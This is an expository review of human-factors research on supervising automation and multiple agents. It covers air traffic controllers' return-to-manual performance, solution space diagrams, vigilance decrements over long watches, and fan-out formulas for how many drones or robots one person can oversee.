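When automation fails to mark a conflict, the supervisor has to find it unaided, possibly after the automation has handled a long run of conflicts correctly. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of automation in this situation in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. They trained 204 students to control simulated air traffic, with about eight aircraft on the screen at a time. For half the students, the computer highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student had to decide whether the aircraft would come too close. For the other half, the computer resolved conflicts itself by sending one of the aircraft 1,000 feet higher.

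Each student worked for an hour and a half and faced 30 conflicts. Both kinds of automation handled 24 of them and failed on the same six. The students who had been using highlights resolved these missed conflicts about 12 seconds faster than those whose computer normally resolved conflicts for them. The two groups did not differ reliably in how many of the six they resolved.

A likely reason for the difference in speed is that the students with highlights were still judging pairs of aircraft throughout the session, while the others mostly had to check that the computer had acted. This fits an earlier review of many studies, cited by Griffiths and colleagues, which found that the more of a task automation takes over, the better people usually do while it works and the worse they do when it fails. Highlighting seems the safer choice if failures are common or serious, but it leaves people with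 more to do. The students with highlights also tried to separate more pairs that would have passed safely.

The experiment can't show whether highlights made people worse at finding unmarked conflicts than they would have been with no automation, because every student had automation in all the test sessions. The failure rate of one in five was also high. People who had seen the automation work hundreds of times without a mistake might take much longer to notice its first failure.

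Students trusted the automation more when it resolved conflicts than when it highlighted them, although both kinds missed the same six conflicts. False highlights may explain the difference. The automation also highlighted 18 pairs that came close without breaking the separation rule, so at most 57 percent of the highlighted pairs (24 of 42) were in conflict. The researchers had told the students that a highlighted pair was not necessarily in conflict, but repeatedly checking harmless pairs may still have made the automation seem less reliable.

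Students were more likely to catch the automation's mistakes when they trusted it more. Griffiths and colleagues asked them to rate their trust, workload and fatigue from 1 to 10 every three minutes. When a student's trust was one point above their own average, their odds of resolving a conflict the automation had missed were about 1.4 times higher. The researchers suggest that trust may have risen as students learned to predict what the automation would get right. But in an earlier experiment by the same group, students responded more slowly as their trust increased, so the link between trust and performance is still uncertain.

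Workload had a larger effect. When a student rated their workload one point above their own average, the odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75, and an extra point of fatigue lowered them by a factor of 1.4. The earlier experiment found no effect of workload. If the newer result holds up, supervisors are most likely to let the automation's misses through when they are busiest and most need its help.

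## Does drawing the conflict itself on the display help?

An alert flags a pair of aircraft, but the supervisor still has to work out how the two will meet and what would keep them apart. Some displays show this by shading the speeds and headings that would bring one aircraft too close to another. Students who had such a drawing found more conflicts, in little more than half the time. They also looked less at the rest of the display, and some misread the drawing.

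### Showing the limits on safe action

Zohrevandi (2022), in *Real-Time Visual Analytics Interfaces to Strengthen Human-Automation Collaboration*, argues that the warning tools controllers use today don't help them decide what to do about a conflict. She recommends ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen proposed in the early 1990s for industrial plants. The designer first identifies the limits on any operator's actions, whatever method they prefer. Some limits are physical, such as how fast an aircraft can fly, and others are rules, such as the 5-mile minimum. The display then shows these limits as well as the state of each agent.

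For example, a fuel gauge shows the state of a car, whereas a map that shades everywhere the car can reach on its remaining fuel shows what the driver can do.

An ecological display leaves the choice of action to the supervisor. In *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control Novices in Conflict Detection*, Borst, Visser and colleagues argue that this suits situations nobody planned for. A computer that recommends a single best action may be wrong when one of its assumptions fails, but a supervisor who can see all the safe options can choose a different action.

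### How the solution space diagram works

The solution space diagram applies this idea to air traffic. Take the earlier crossing, in which A flies east and B flies north, both at 480 knots, and B starts 40 miles east and 34 miles south of A. They will pass 4.2 miles apart, which is a conflict. The diagram for A takes five steps:

1. Draw two circles around A. The direction of a point from the centre stands for a heading, and its distance from the centre stands for a speed. If A can fly at 420 to 510 knots, the inner circle is 420 and the outer one 510, and every point between them is something A could do.
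2. Draw a line from the centre to the point for A's current heading and speed. It runs east and its tip is at 480 knots.
3. From A, draw two lines that just touch a circle of 5 miles around B. They form a narrow wedge. If B were standing still, A would come too close by flying in any direction inside the wedge.
4. Shift the wedge north by 480 knots on the diagram's speed scale, because B is moving north at that speed.
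5. Shade the part of the wedge between the circles in red. If the tip of A's line is in the red, the aircraft are in conflict.

The shift in step 4 is needed because separation depends on how A moves relative to B. If A's velocity is *u*, B's is *w* and they are *d* miles apart, *u* is unsafe when *u* − *w* points within arcsin(5/*d*) of the direction from A to B. Here *d* is 52 miles, so the limit is 5.5 degrees on either side. This repeats the closest-approach calculation for every speed and heading at once.

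In the example, the tip of A's line is just inside the red. At its present speed, A can get clear by turning 2 degrees right, which takes it behind B. A left turn would have to be more than 20 degrees. Slowing to 466 knots would also work, but speeding up would not, because A would have to exceed 688 knots. A controller with an ordinary radar display would have to estimate each of these turns and speeds separately.

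Each of the other aircraft adds a wedge, and the unshaded area is the solution space. Since each diagram compares one aircraft with all the others, 19 diagrams would cover all 190 pairs among 20 aircraft. But the diagram appears only for the aircraft the controller has selected, so it helps more with judging a conflict than with noticing one. A controller who doesn't suspect a conflict with an aircraft has little reason to open its diagram, and may still need an alert. The basic diagram also leaves out altitude.

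The same construction would work for drones, with a smaller circle in step 3. It has no direct equivalent for software agents.

### Testing the diagram on students

In *Augmented Visual Feedback* (2020), Eisma, Borst and colleagues tested the diagram on 24 engineering students. Each student saw a series of still pictures, for ten seconds apiece, of two aircraft converging at the same altitude, and pressed the spacebar if they thought the two were in conflict. The aircraft were going to collide in 18 of the 36 main pictures and would pass 7 miles apart in the rest. One group had the diagram drawn around one of the two aircraft, and the other group had no diagram.

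| | Without diagram | With diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts reported | 79.1% | 93.4% |
| Average time to report a conflict | 4.6 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| False alarms on safe pairs | 17.5% | 14.6% |
| Rated difficulty, from 0 to 10 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Looking time spent on the aircraft that could have the diagram | 29% | 57% |
| Looking time spent on the other aircraft | 25% | 13% |
| Looking time spent along the paths to the crossing | 17% | 10% |

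The diagram clearly helped the students tell conflicts from safe pairs. Their *d′*, a measure of that ability, rose from about 1.7 to 2.6 when calculated from these average rates, although the small drop in false alarms could be due to chance. The diagram was always right, so anyone who read it correctly could have scored 100 percent.

Most of the false alarms with the diagram came from one misunderstanding. In six of the safe pictures, the aircraft's line ran through the red but its tip came out on the far side. Points along the line stand for slower speeds on the same heading, so this pattern means that the aircraft would be in conflict if it slowed down. At its current speed it is safe. In each of these pictures, three or four of the 11 students with the diagram reported a conflict. (The paper is inconsistent about which group had 11 people and which had 13, but its percentages fit 11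 with the diagram.)

Those six pictures account for 21 of the group's 29 false alarms. On the other twelve safe pictures, the false-alarm rate was about 6 percent. The instructions had explained that only the tip counts, but the students had seen just one example of a conflict and one of a safe pair. A few more examples, including one where the line passes through the red, might prevent many of these false alarms.

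The change in where people looked is harder to fix with training. Students with the diagram looked at it more than half the time, and looked at the other aircraft about half as much as students without it did. This did no harm in the experiment, because the diagram showed the answer. Eisma and colleagues worry that people who rely on the diagram instead of comparing the aircraft will not notice when it is wrong. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because the diagram was never wrong. The researchers also suggest that a simpler warning, or full automation if it is reliable enough, might be better, but they tested neither.

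A controller who has to search among 20 aircraft has much more to lose by looking at one place for half the time.

### Drawing altitude and time as well

Controllers often resolve conflicts by changing an aircraft's altitude, which the basic diagram doesn't cover. In *Exploring Effects of Ecological Visual Analytics Interfaces on Experts’ and Novices’ Decision-Making*, Zohrevandi, Westin and colleagues (2022) tested two displays that do, with 45 students who had no air traffic control experience. Both displays added a circular chart to the radar map. One plotted the time left before each conflict around the circle, like a clock, and altitude outwards from the centre. The other swapped the two. Each aircraft in conflict had a round symbol that showed which headings and rates of climb or descent would leave it in conflict.

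Every student used one of these displays and a plain one, which had the radar map and a chart listing the conflicts. Both kinds showed which aircraft were in conflict, so the study tested whether people could understand and resolve the conflicts, not whether they could find them.

The students answered ten questions about the traffic on each display. With the clock version, the median student got 1.5 wrong and took 289 seconds, compared with 5 wrong and 457 seconds on the plain display. The results for the other version were similar. The large advantage is unsurprising, because several of the questions were about altitudes or heading changes that the new displays showed and that students had to work out for themselves on the plain one.

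The students did better with the plain display on two questions about how the aircraft would meet, for example head-on or with one catching up to the other. One group answered these questions faster with it, and the other answered them more accurately. The new displays also included the radar map, which shows this directly. Perhaps the students were trying to read the answer from the new symbols when the map would have been easier.

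The students then resolved five conflicts in simulated traffic. With the plain display, 12 of the 38 students whose data were analyzed tried to finish without dealing with the least urgent conflict, although it was on the chart. None of the 12 did this with the new displays. Students also resolved the conflicts sooner with the new displays, but their workload ratings did not differ reliably between displays.

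Layout affected the order in which students handled conflicts, even when the information was the same. More students handled them in order of urgency with the clock version than with the plain display. With the other version, the number who departed from that order rose from 1 to 6 out of 18.

In an earlier experiment by Zohrevandi and colleagues, 14 licensed controllers also understood conflicts faster and more accurately with the new displays, so the benefit isn't limited to beginners. But the researchers excluded seven of the 45 students for being unusually slow, so the results may understate how hard some people find such displays to learn.

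### When the data behind the drawing are wrong

A drawing of the conflict is only as accurate as the positions it uses. Suppose B's reported position in the crossing above lags 7.5 miles behind its true position. Some studies have found errors this large in the positions that aircraft broadcast. The red wedge would then be in the wrong place. A 10-degree left turn would look safe for A, with a predicted miss distance of 6.1 miles, but would actually bring the two aircraft within about a third of a mile of each other.

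If the map uses radar positions and the diagram uses broadcast ones, an attentive controller might notice that the wedge doesn't line up with B. In this example the wedge would be off by less than 6 degrees, which is easy to overlook.

In 2017, researchers at Delft University of Technology tested whether people would spot an error of this kind. Sixteen students and staff who already knew the diagram watched about 11 aircraft at a time while a computer recommended what to do with some of them. If a participant did nothing for 30 seconds, the computer carried out its recommendation. In some runs, the reported position of one aircraft lagged by 7.5 miles, which made three of the four recommendations wrong. All sixteen participants had the diagram, but for half of them, clicking on a wedge also highlighted the aircraft that caused it, and pointing at an aircraft highlighted its wedge.

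The people with these highlights were better at identifying the faulty aircraft and explaining what was wrong with it in irregular traffic, but not reliably so in orderly traffic. The result for irregular traffic was only just statistically significant, with eight people in each group, so it needs repeating.

People who spotted the fault did not reliably reject the bad advice, and both groups accepted much of it. This was partly an artifact of the experiment, in which people could control an aircraft by hand only after the computer had given advice about it. Many accepted the advice as a quick way to take over. The highlights also seemed to show them other solutions, which encouraged them to work around the computer.

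The experiment can't show whether the diagram makes faulty data easier or harder to notice, because every participant used it. The participants also knew that errors might occur and had seen two in training, so they were probably more watchful than long-term users would be.

### Learning from the drawing

People who rely on the drawing may also never learn to judge conflicts without it, or may forget how. Borst and colleagues trained 16 aerospace students to resolve conflicts, half with the solution space diagram and half without. All of them then took a test on an ordinary radar display, and the two groups did not differ reliably. The students who had trained with the diagram seemed to think longer before acting, and occasionally solved kinds of conflict they had not met before.

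This result is mildly reassuring, but groups of eight are too small to rule out harm or benefit. The training lasted about three hours and ended with ten exercises without the diagram, so the students had little chance to become dependent on it.

### From the laboratory to the control room

Since March 2024, controllers at the Maastricht centre, which handles upper airspace in part of north-western Europe, have had a tool based on this research. It helps them resolve conflicts by showing which headings and speeds are blocked. TU Delft (2024) reports that the tool lets controllers decide faster and more intuitively. The university has an interest in the tool's success because its researchers developed the underlying idea, though one of them, Clark Borst, also co-authored the more sceptical experiment with students.

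Designers have to decide how much of the problem to draw. *Solution Space Path Planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) describes another display that shades the places where a controller should not put a turning point in an aircraft's route. It allows only one turning point at a time, which keeps the picture simple but can rule out efficient routes when several other aircraft are in the way.

People who can see all the safe options don't necessarily choose the most efficient one. In *Coordination in Multi-Actor Self-Separation in Complex Airspace Environments*, Tegginamani Shiva Kumar (2018) had several people use the diagram at the same time to keep their aircraft apart. They did so safely, but less efficiently than an algorithm given the same traffic. Zou and colleagues propose letting a computer search the solution space for routes with several turns. In simulated Dutch traffic, this took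 about 4 milliseconds per route. They designed the method so that controllers could follow how it finds a route, but have not yet tested whether controllers can.

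## What do longer watches and more agents do to detection?

The students who tested the solution space diagram had to concentrate for only ten seconds at a time, but a supervisor at work may watch for hours while nothing goes wrong. In two-hour simulated radar watches, students monitoring 16 aircraft missed about three times as many hard-to-see problems in the second hour as in the first, while those monitoring 8 missed almost none.

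### Three kinds of load

A drone operator's monitoring load can grow because the operator watches eight drones instead of four, because the same four drones need attention twice as often, or because the watch lasts three hours instead of one. More drones make each round of checking longer. More events that need attention interrupt the checking, though they may also keep the operator alert. A longer watch doesn't change what the screen shows, so any decline in detection has to come from the operator.

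The number of agents and the rate of events are hard to separate in an experiment. Suppose a display shows 20 faults an hour. With 4 aircraft, each one has a fault every 12 minutes on average, and with 16 aircraft, every 48 minutes. The supervisor of 16 has more aircraft to check, and each check is less likely to find a fault. If the experimenter keeps the rate per aircraft constant instead, 16 aircraft will produce 80 faults an hour, and the supervisor will have more faults to handle as well as more aircraft to check.

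### Two hours at a simulated radar

The fall in detection as a watch goes on is called the vigilance decrement. According to *Workload Transition*, research on it began after wartime radar observers, although well trained and motivated, missed more signals the longer they watched, and submarines got past them. The Royal Air Force asked for help, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised the Clock Test, in which people watched a pointer move around a dial in equal steps and reported the occasional double step. Their performance also got worse the longer they watched.

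In laboratory tasks like this one, most of the decline comes in the first half hour. The signals in these tasks are usually faint and brief, whereas two aircraft in conflict stay on the screen for minutes, so some critics doubted that the decline mattered in real monitoring. Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone (1977), in *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance*, tested whether the decline depended on the number of aircraft.

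Forty-eight male students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. A third of them had 4 aircraft to watch, a third had 8 and a third had 16. About every three minutes, the altitude in one aircraft's label changed to 999, and the student had up to a minute to press a button.

| Aircraft on screen | Average detection time | Change over two hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 seconds | None reliable |
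| 8 | 3.7 seconds | None reliable |
| 16 | 7.6 seconds | Slower |

The students missed only one of the 1,920 faults. With 16 aircraft, a student's longest delay in each half hour rose from an average of 17 seconds at the start of the watch to 23 at the end, while the shortest delay did not reliably change. The students could still respond quickly late in the watch, but they seem to have had more lapses of attention. Some closed their eyes, but only for 2.4 seconds on average, which is too short to explain the longest delays.

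Earlier experiments reviewed by Thackray and colleagues differ in how much crowded displays added to the decline. Adams, Stenson and Humes had people watch 6 or 36 symbols for three hours, and both groups slowed by only about a second. Howell, Johnston and Goldstein tested displays of up to 32 symbols for 100 minutes. On the most crowded display, with infrequent signals, average detection time rose from 8 to 22 seconds. Thackray and colleagues could not readily explain the difference.

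### Problems that take some finding

In *The Effect of Visual Taskload on Critical Flicker Frequency (CFF) Change*, Thackray and Touchstone (1985) had students look for two kinds of problem during one two-hour watch. One was a label that read 999, which a student could recognize as wrong without comparing it with anything else. The other was two aircraft at the same altitude, which was harder to find because each label looked normal.

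Forty students monitored either 8 or 16 aircraft, divided equally between two flight paths that did not cross. In each half hour, three aircraft lost their altitude reading, which the display replaced with XXX. Six times in each half hour, two aircraft on the same path had the same altitude. Students had 90 seconds to notice each problem.

The lost readings were easy to notice, and students almost never missed one. The 20 students with 8 aircraft missed only one same-altitude pair between them. With 16 aircraft, 15 of the 20 students missed at least one pair. On average, they missed 0.6 of the 12 pairs in the first hour and 1.6 of 12 in the second.

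Doubling the number of aircraft from 8 to 16 more than quadrupled the possible same-path comparisons, from 12 pairs with four aircraft on each of two paths to 56 with eight on each. The result therefore doesn't show that attention fails at a fixed number of agents between 8 and 16. Students with 8 aircraft also took longer to find the pairs as the watch went on, so having fewer aircraft didn't fully prevent the slowdown.

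A "miss" here means that the student did not report the pair within 90 seconds, so some students might have found it later. But two aircraft flying towards each other, each at 450 knots, get 22.5 nautical miles closer in that time, so finding the pair after that could be too late.

In *An Evaluation of the Effects of High Visual Taskload*, Thackray and Touchstone (1988) repeated the task with 48 students, all monitoring 16 aircraft. The average time to find a same-altitude pair rose from 19.8 seconds in the first half hour to 28.8 in the last. Students missed 4 percent of these pairs in the first hour and 13 percent in the second. They noticed every lost reading and were no slower to do so at the end than at the start.

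The researchers also filmed the students' faces and had usable footage for 40 of the 98 missed pairs. In 39 of those cases the student was scanning the screen with open eyes, and no student was asleep in any of the 40.

Once students had found a pair, they judged it as quickly and accurately in the second hour as in the first, taking about six seconds to decide whether the aircraft were heading towards each other. Their memory for pairs they had already checked did not get worse either. The long watch apparently hurt their ability to notice pairs more than their ability to judge them, although this judgement was much easier than working out a miss distance.

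Experience reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. In *Performance of Air Traffic Control Specialists (ATCS's)*, Thackray and Touchstone (1982) tested 16 FAA Academy instructors who had worked as controllers for more than ten years on average. The instructors watched 16 aircraft for two hours and reported any altitude outside set limits. Fourteen caught all 40 faults, and the other two missed one each. In a comparison group of 16 students from an earlier experiment, five missed two to four each. The instructors were also faster throughout, but both groups slowed by a similar amount after 90 minutes.

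### Boredom or exhaustion?

One account of the vigilance decrement is that watching gives people too little stimulation, so their minds wander because they find nothing almost every time they look at the screen. The other account is that searching and comparing use up attention faster than people can recover it. A supervisor might look equally inattentive in either case, but would need different help.

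The results on event rate support the view that performance declines because people get too little stimulation. In the experiment by Howell and colleagues, the decline on crowded displays disappeared when signals came about twice as often. If the students had been exhausted, extra signals should have made the decline worse. In a three-hour watch, Adams and colleagues asked half of the people to judge the nature and location of each change they detected. Performance declined only among the other half, who just had to report a change.

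The 1985 experiment supports exhaustion over boredom as the explanation for the rise in misses. A display with 8 aircraft should be at least as boring as one with 16, yet misses rose only with 16. Thackray and Touchstone also measured critical flicker frequency, the rate at which a flashing light begins to look steady. It tends to fall when people are mentally tired. It fell by about one flash a second among students who had monitored 16 aircraft, but not among those who had monitored 8.

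The flicker test is weak evidence on its own. Thackray and Touchstone describe other research in which the rate fell after very monotonous work as well as after very demanding work. In the 1985 experiment, the students whose rate fell most did not reliably miss more pairs, and the two groups reported similar increases in tiredness and boredom.

Jerison and Pickett proposed that people keep looking carefully when they often find something, and become less attentive when they rarely do. This theory might reconcile some of these results. Adding aircraft without adding faults makes people less likely to find a fault each time they look, while adding faults makes them more likely to. This would explain why crowding hurt detection and frequent signals helped. It would not explain why people watching 36 symbols in the experiment by Adams and colleagues declined no more than those watching 6.

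Both processes could easily occur in the same watch. A supervisor may have too little to act on and too much to check, as the students with 16 aircraft did.

### When conflicts are rare

People also tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Unlike the vigilance decrement, it doesn't require a long watch. Even in the first minute, someone who has learned not to expect conflicts may search less thoroughly or want stronger evidence before reporting one.

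Signal detection theory shows how large the change in reporting could be. Let *p* be the share of pairs that are in conflict, and suppose that the evidence for a conflict varies from pair to pair along a normal curve. A supervisor who wants to make as few errors as possible, counting misses and false alarms equally, should report a conflict when the evidence exceeds

threshold = *d′*/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/*d′*.

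The threshold is measured in standard deviations above the average for harmless pairs. For a supervisor with a *d′* of 2.5, the threshold is 1.25 when half of the pairs are in conflict, and the supervisor misses 11 percent of conflicts. When only 1 percent of pairs are in conflict, the threshold rises to about 3.1 and the supervisor misses 72 percent, even though *d′* is unchanged.

Supervisors should give misses more weight than false alarms. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold in the second case falls back to 1.25. Controllers know how bad a miss is, and they were quick to intervene in the experiments on pairs of aircraft described earlier. That should protect them against part of the effect, but it may not stop them from searching less thoroughly, because they can only weigh up the conflicts they notice.

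Howell and colleagues' results fit the idea that people miss more signals when signals are rare, but even in their slower condition a signal came every 100 seconds on average. The average gap in Thackray and colleagues' experiments was about three minutes. A supervisor of reliable agents might go a whole shift without a conflict, a far longer gap than these experiments tested.

### Controlling traffic or only watching it

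Metzger and Parasuraman tested how well controllers detect conflicts when they only monitor traffic, as they would have under free flight. *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control* (2026), a page of research notes on their 2001 experiment, gives the main figures.

Certified air traffic controllers worked the same simulated traffic in two ways. In active control, they detected possible conflicts and issued clearances to resolve them. In passive monitoring, they only clicked a button when they detected a possible conflict. The screen showed about 11 aircraft in moderate traffic and 17 in heavy traffic. The researchers rotated the sectors and changed the call signs so that the controllers would not recognise the repeated scenarios.

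Controllers reported conflicts about 251 seconds ahead when they were in control and about 197 seconds ahead when they were monitoring. Monitoring delayed detection by almost two minutes in heavy traffic but did not delay it in moderate traffic.

The controllers' role did not reliably change how many conflicts they missed. They missed 15 percent in moderate traffic and 65 percent in heavy traffic. Going from 11 aircraft to 17 raises the number of pairs of aircraft from 55 to 136, so the extra traffic may have overloaded them in both roles. The unstructured airspace was also new to them, and practice might reduce both the misses and the delay.

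Controllers gave similar workload ratings for monitoring and active control, even though they had no conflicts to resolve when monitoring. Metzger and Parasuraman suggest that controllers in the active role had less monitoring to do, but that resolving conflicts made up the difference. Controllers also seemed to remember altitudes better after active control, recalling 17 percent compared with 6 percent after monitoring, though the difference fell short of clear statistical significance.

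In *Air Traffic Controller Performance and Workload Under Mature Free Flight* (Duley, Masalonis and colleagues, 2001), controllers monitored 11 or 17 aircraft in 30-minute scenarios, some of which included aircraft that manoeuvred to avoid one another. The controllers had difficulty with detection even in these short sessions. Since they were monitoring in every scenario, the difficulty may have come from the traffic and not from their passive role.

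The active role may have helped because issuing clearances forces a controller to think about where aircraft are going. A manual task alone is probably not enough. In the 1982 experiment with FAA instructors, half corrected each faulty altitude with a light pen, while the other half waited for the computer to correct it. Those who made the correction detected faults somewhat faster, but the difference was not reliable. With eight people in each group, Thackray and Touchstone could have missed a real benefit. But instructors made the correction after they had found the fault, so it gave them no new reason to study the other aircraft.

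### Feeling a hazard through a vest

A supervisor watching several screens could receive some information by touch. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, tested this with 18 students and research staff at Cranfield University. The participants monitored a simulated self-driving car or drone. After it had travelled for about ten seconds, up to three other vehicles converged on it, and the participants then reported how many had approached, from where and in what order.

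Participants did the task with camera images alone, with a vibrating vest alone and with both. In the car scenario, a vibration on the back showed the direction of each approaching vehicle. In the drone scenario, a vibration on the chest or abdomen also showed whether the hazard came from above or below. Each vibration lasted one second and stayed in one place, because moving vibrations had confused people in pilot tests when several hazards appeared at once.

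After each trial, participants rated their own workload with NASA-TLX and their own situation awareness with SART (Situation Awareness Rating Technique). The SART score adds ratings of how well they understood the situation and how much attention they could give it, then subtracts ratings of how much attention it demanded.

| Vehicle and rating | Screens only | Vest only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
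| Car, awareness | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Drone, awareness | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Car, workload | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Drone, workload | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

(The paper's text gives 23.7 for the car with both, but its component scores fit the 25.5 in its table.)

The vest reliably raised participants' ratings of their awareness, with or without the screens, but did not reliably change their workload. They rated their awareness lower and their workload higher for the drone than for the car. Hazards could come from 14 positions at three heights for the drone, but from only 8 positions on one level for the car, so either the number of positions or the added height could explain the difference.

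Oddly, people felt more aware with the screens switched off than with the screens alone. SART measures how aware people feel, and Wang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which it tracked confidence more closely than knowledge. Someone who feels three taps may be sure that there are three hazards, while someone searching four camera pictures may worry about having missed one. The participants' reports could have shown whether their confidence was justified, but the paper gives no accuracy figures.

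The vest also signalled every hazard correctly and never gave a false alarm. The trials were short, and a sound announced the start of each encounter. The results are a reason to test vibration in long watches with rare hazards, when a supervisor may be looking elsewhere, but they don't show that it would prevent lapses there.

### Breaks, test events and active work

The simplest remedy is to shorten the watch. Controllers and students both slowed after 90 minutes in the 1982 experiment, and students missed three times as many same-altitude pairs in the second hour of the 1988 experiment. These results suggest giving people a break before 90 minutes, and perhaps sooner when problems are hard to see. But none of the experiments included a break, so they can't show how long one should be or how much of the lost performance it would restore.

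Rotation can mean swapping supervisors or moving one supervisor between tasks. A different task might be enough for a bored supervisor, but an exhausted one needs to rest, and moving to another crowded display probably won't help. Bringing in a rested supervisor should help in either case, but that person doesn't yet know what the agents are doing. The two could watch together for a few minutes before the first one leaves, though this takes some of the second person's time.

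To make up for the rarity of real conflicts, the computer occasionally shows a false one and afterwards tells the supervisor it was a test. Airport X-ray systems do this by adding images of weapons to pictures of real bags. There is some reason to expect a benefit, because Howell and colleagues found that frequent signals prevented the decline on crowded displays.

The threshold formula also predicts that adding test conflicts would increase false alarms. Suppose 1,000 pairs of aircraft include 10 real conflicts, and 90 test conflicts are added. If the supervisor has a *d′* of 2.5, still wants to make as few errors as possible and can't tell the tests from real conflicts, the share of real conflicts detected should rise from 28 to 63 percent. False alarms on the 990 harmless pairs should rise from about 1 to about 15. The supervisor might also be busy with a test when a real conflict develops.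 A working system would have to withdraw its tests whenever the traffic became difficult. For real aircraft, it would also have to ensure that no instruction meant for a test conflict reached a crew.

There is better evidence for letting supervisors keep some active work, since controllers found conflicts earlier in heavy traffic when they were directing it. In the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, students also reacted faster to missed conflicts if they normally resolved conflicts themselves. The work should require the supervisor to think about how the agents will affect one another. Checking an agent's route against the others before approving it might do that, but pressing a button every ten minutes to prove one is awake would not. Too much active work would leave less time to watch the other agents.

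Designers can also make problems easier to see. Over two hours, students in the 1988 experiment noticed every lost altitude reading but missed more and more of the same-altitude pairs, which they had to find by comparison. Flashing symbols also stayed easy to detect under high load in the intruder experiment described earlier. If the computer can recognise a same-altitude pair, it should mark it rather than leave a tired person to find it. The supervisor would then be left with the conflicts the computer can't recognise, which are likely to be rare and hard to see.

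## How many agents can one person supervise?

Studies of how many agents one person can supervise have produced estimates from one or two drones to about 100 robots. The estimates differ mostly because some agents need more attention than others. Steering a drone takes nearly all of a person's attention, while an aircraft that a computer keeps clear of traffic may need none for long periods. Simple formulas use the attention each agent needs to estimate how many a person can supervise, but they assume that the agents don't interfere with each other and that the supervisor notices their problems.

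### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of agents one person can keep working effectively. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long an agent works acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the supervisor needs to bring it back to acceptable work. Then

fan-out = NT/IT + 1.

If each agent works alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, the fan-out is 10. After helping one agent, the supervisor helps each of the other nine for a minute and gets back to the first just as it needs help again.

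Olsen and Goodrich write the formula as (IE + NT)/IE, replacing interaction time with "interaction effort". They prefer effort because most of the work is thinking, which is hard for an observer to time. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measure how many robots a person keeps active, then use a similar formula to calculate the effort. By the formula above, someone who can keep 4 robots active when each can be left alone for 9 minutes spends about 3 minutes on each.

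Neglect time depends on the task and the supervisor as well as the agent. A robot that stops whenever it meets an obstacle will stop sooner among dense trees than in an open field, and a supervisor who doesn't trust it will step in before it needs help. Designers can raise fan-out without getting more work done, for example by slowing the robot so that it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Olsen and Goodrich also warn that a more independent robot may need more attention overall if it takes much longer to instruct.

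### Adding waiting time

The first formula assumes that the supervisor responds at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time an agent spends waiting (WT):

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

If each request waits one minute, the number of agents in the example falls from 10 to 9/2 + 1 = 5.5. An agent may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help.

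Cummings and Mitchell measured how long simulated drones waited for attention in a study of 12 people, most of them military officers or officer cadets. Each person oversaw four drones attacking air defences in two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. People took an average of 82 seconds to deal with a drone's problem after selecting it. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in the queue, but 264 seconds when the person had not noticed the problem. In the busier session, waits caused by unnoticed problems made up 72 percent of the total delay.

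Including the waiting time lowered the estimated fan-out in that session by 36 to 67 percent, depending on how much the computer helped. The smallest drop came with a version that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version predicted busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. People who used it became absorbed in improving the schedule and neglected drones that needed attention.

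Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain. The researchers also inferred from mouse clicks and time stamps whether someone had noticed a problem, so they could not distinguish a person who was silently thinking about what to do from one who had missed it.

The formula also counts waiting as if it took up the supervisor's time. That makes sense when the supervisor sits idle without noticing a problem. When agents are queueing, however, the supervisor is helping another agent, and the formula already counts that help. Suppose the supervisor in the example has 10 agents and each waits a minute per request. A full cycle then lasts 11 minutes, and the supervisor is busy for 10 of them. Each agent works for 9 minutes out of 11 instead of 9 out of 10, which may be acceptable. The 5.5 is therefore better read as an allowance for delay than as the point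 where the supervisor runs out of time. Cummings and Mitchell call their formula a more conservative upper limit, not a prediction of the exact number.

### Bursts, interference and silent errors

Neither formula describes what happens when several agents need help at once. In the table, each agent still works alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help on average, but both times vary at random, following an exponential distribution. The supervisor helps the agents in the order they ask.

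| Agents | Time the supervisor is busy | Average wait | Agents working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 0.5 minutes | 4.3 |
| 7 | 64% | 1.0 minutes | 5.7 |
| 10 | 83% | 2.0 minutes | 7.5 |
| 15 | 98% | 5.3 minutes | 8.8 |

Going from 10 agents to 15 adds only 1.3 working agents and more than doubles the wait. Olsen and Goodrich expect the same levelling off in practice and suggest measuring fan-out by adding robots until the results stop improving. A sensible limit may be lower still, because Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Staying below that level in this example would mean stopping at about 7 agents.

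When agents interfere with each other, they add work that grows with the number of pairs. Suppose each pair comes into conflict once every three hours, and each conflict takes the supervisor 2 minutes. Ten agents make 45 pairs, so their conflicts would take up half of the supervisor's time, which requests from individual agents already fill. Even if those requests arrive evenly, the limit falls from 10 agents to 7.

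When agents conflict with each other, making them more independent helps less than the basic formula suggests. If each agent could work alone for 19 minutes instead of 9, the formula would give a fan-out of 20, but with the same rate of conflicts the limit would be only 10. One person could supervise more agents only if they conflicted less often or settled their own conflicts.

*A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* reports an experiment in which participants found three drones manageable but had more difficulty with more than six. The researchers attributed this mainly to interactions between drones, which increased much faster than routine checks as drones were added. Grouping the drones into teams relieved participants of some of this work.

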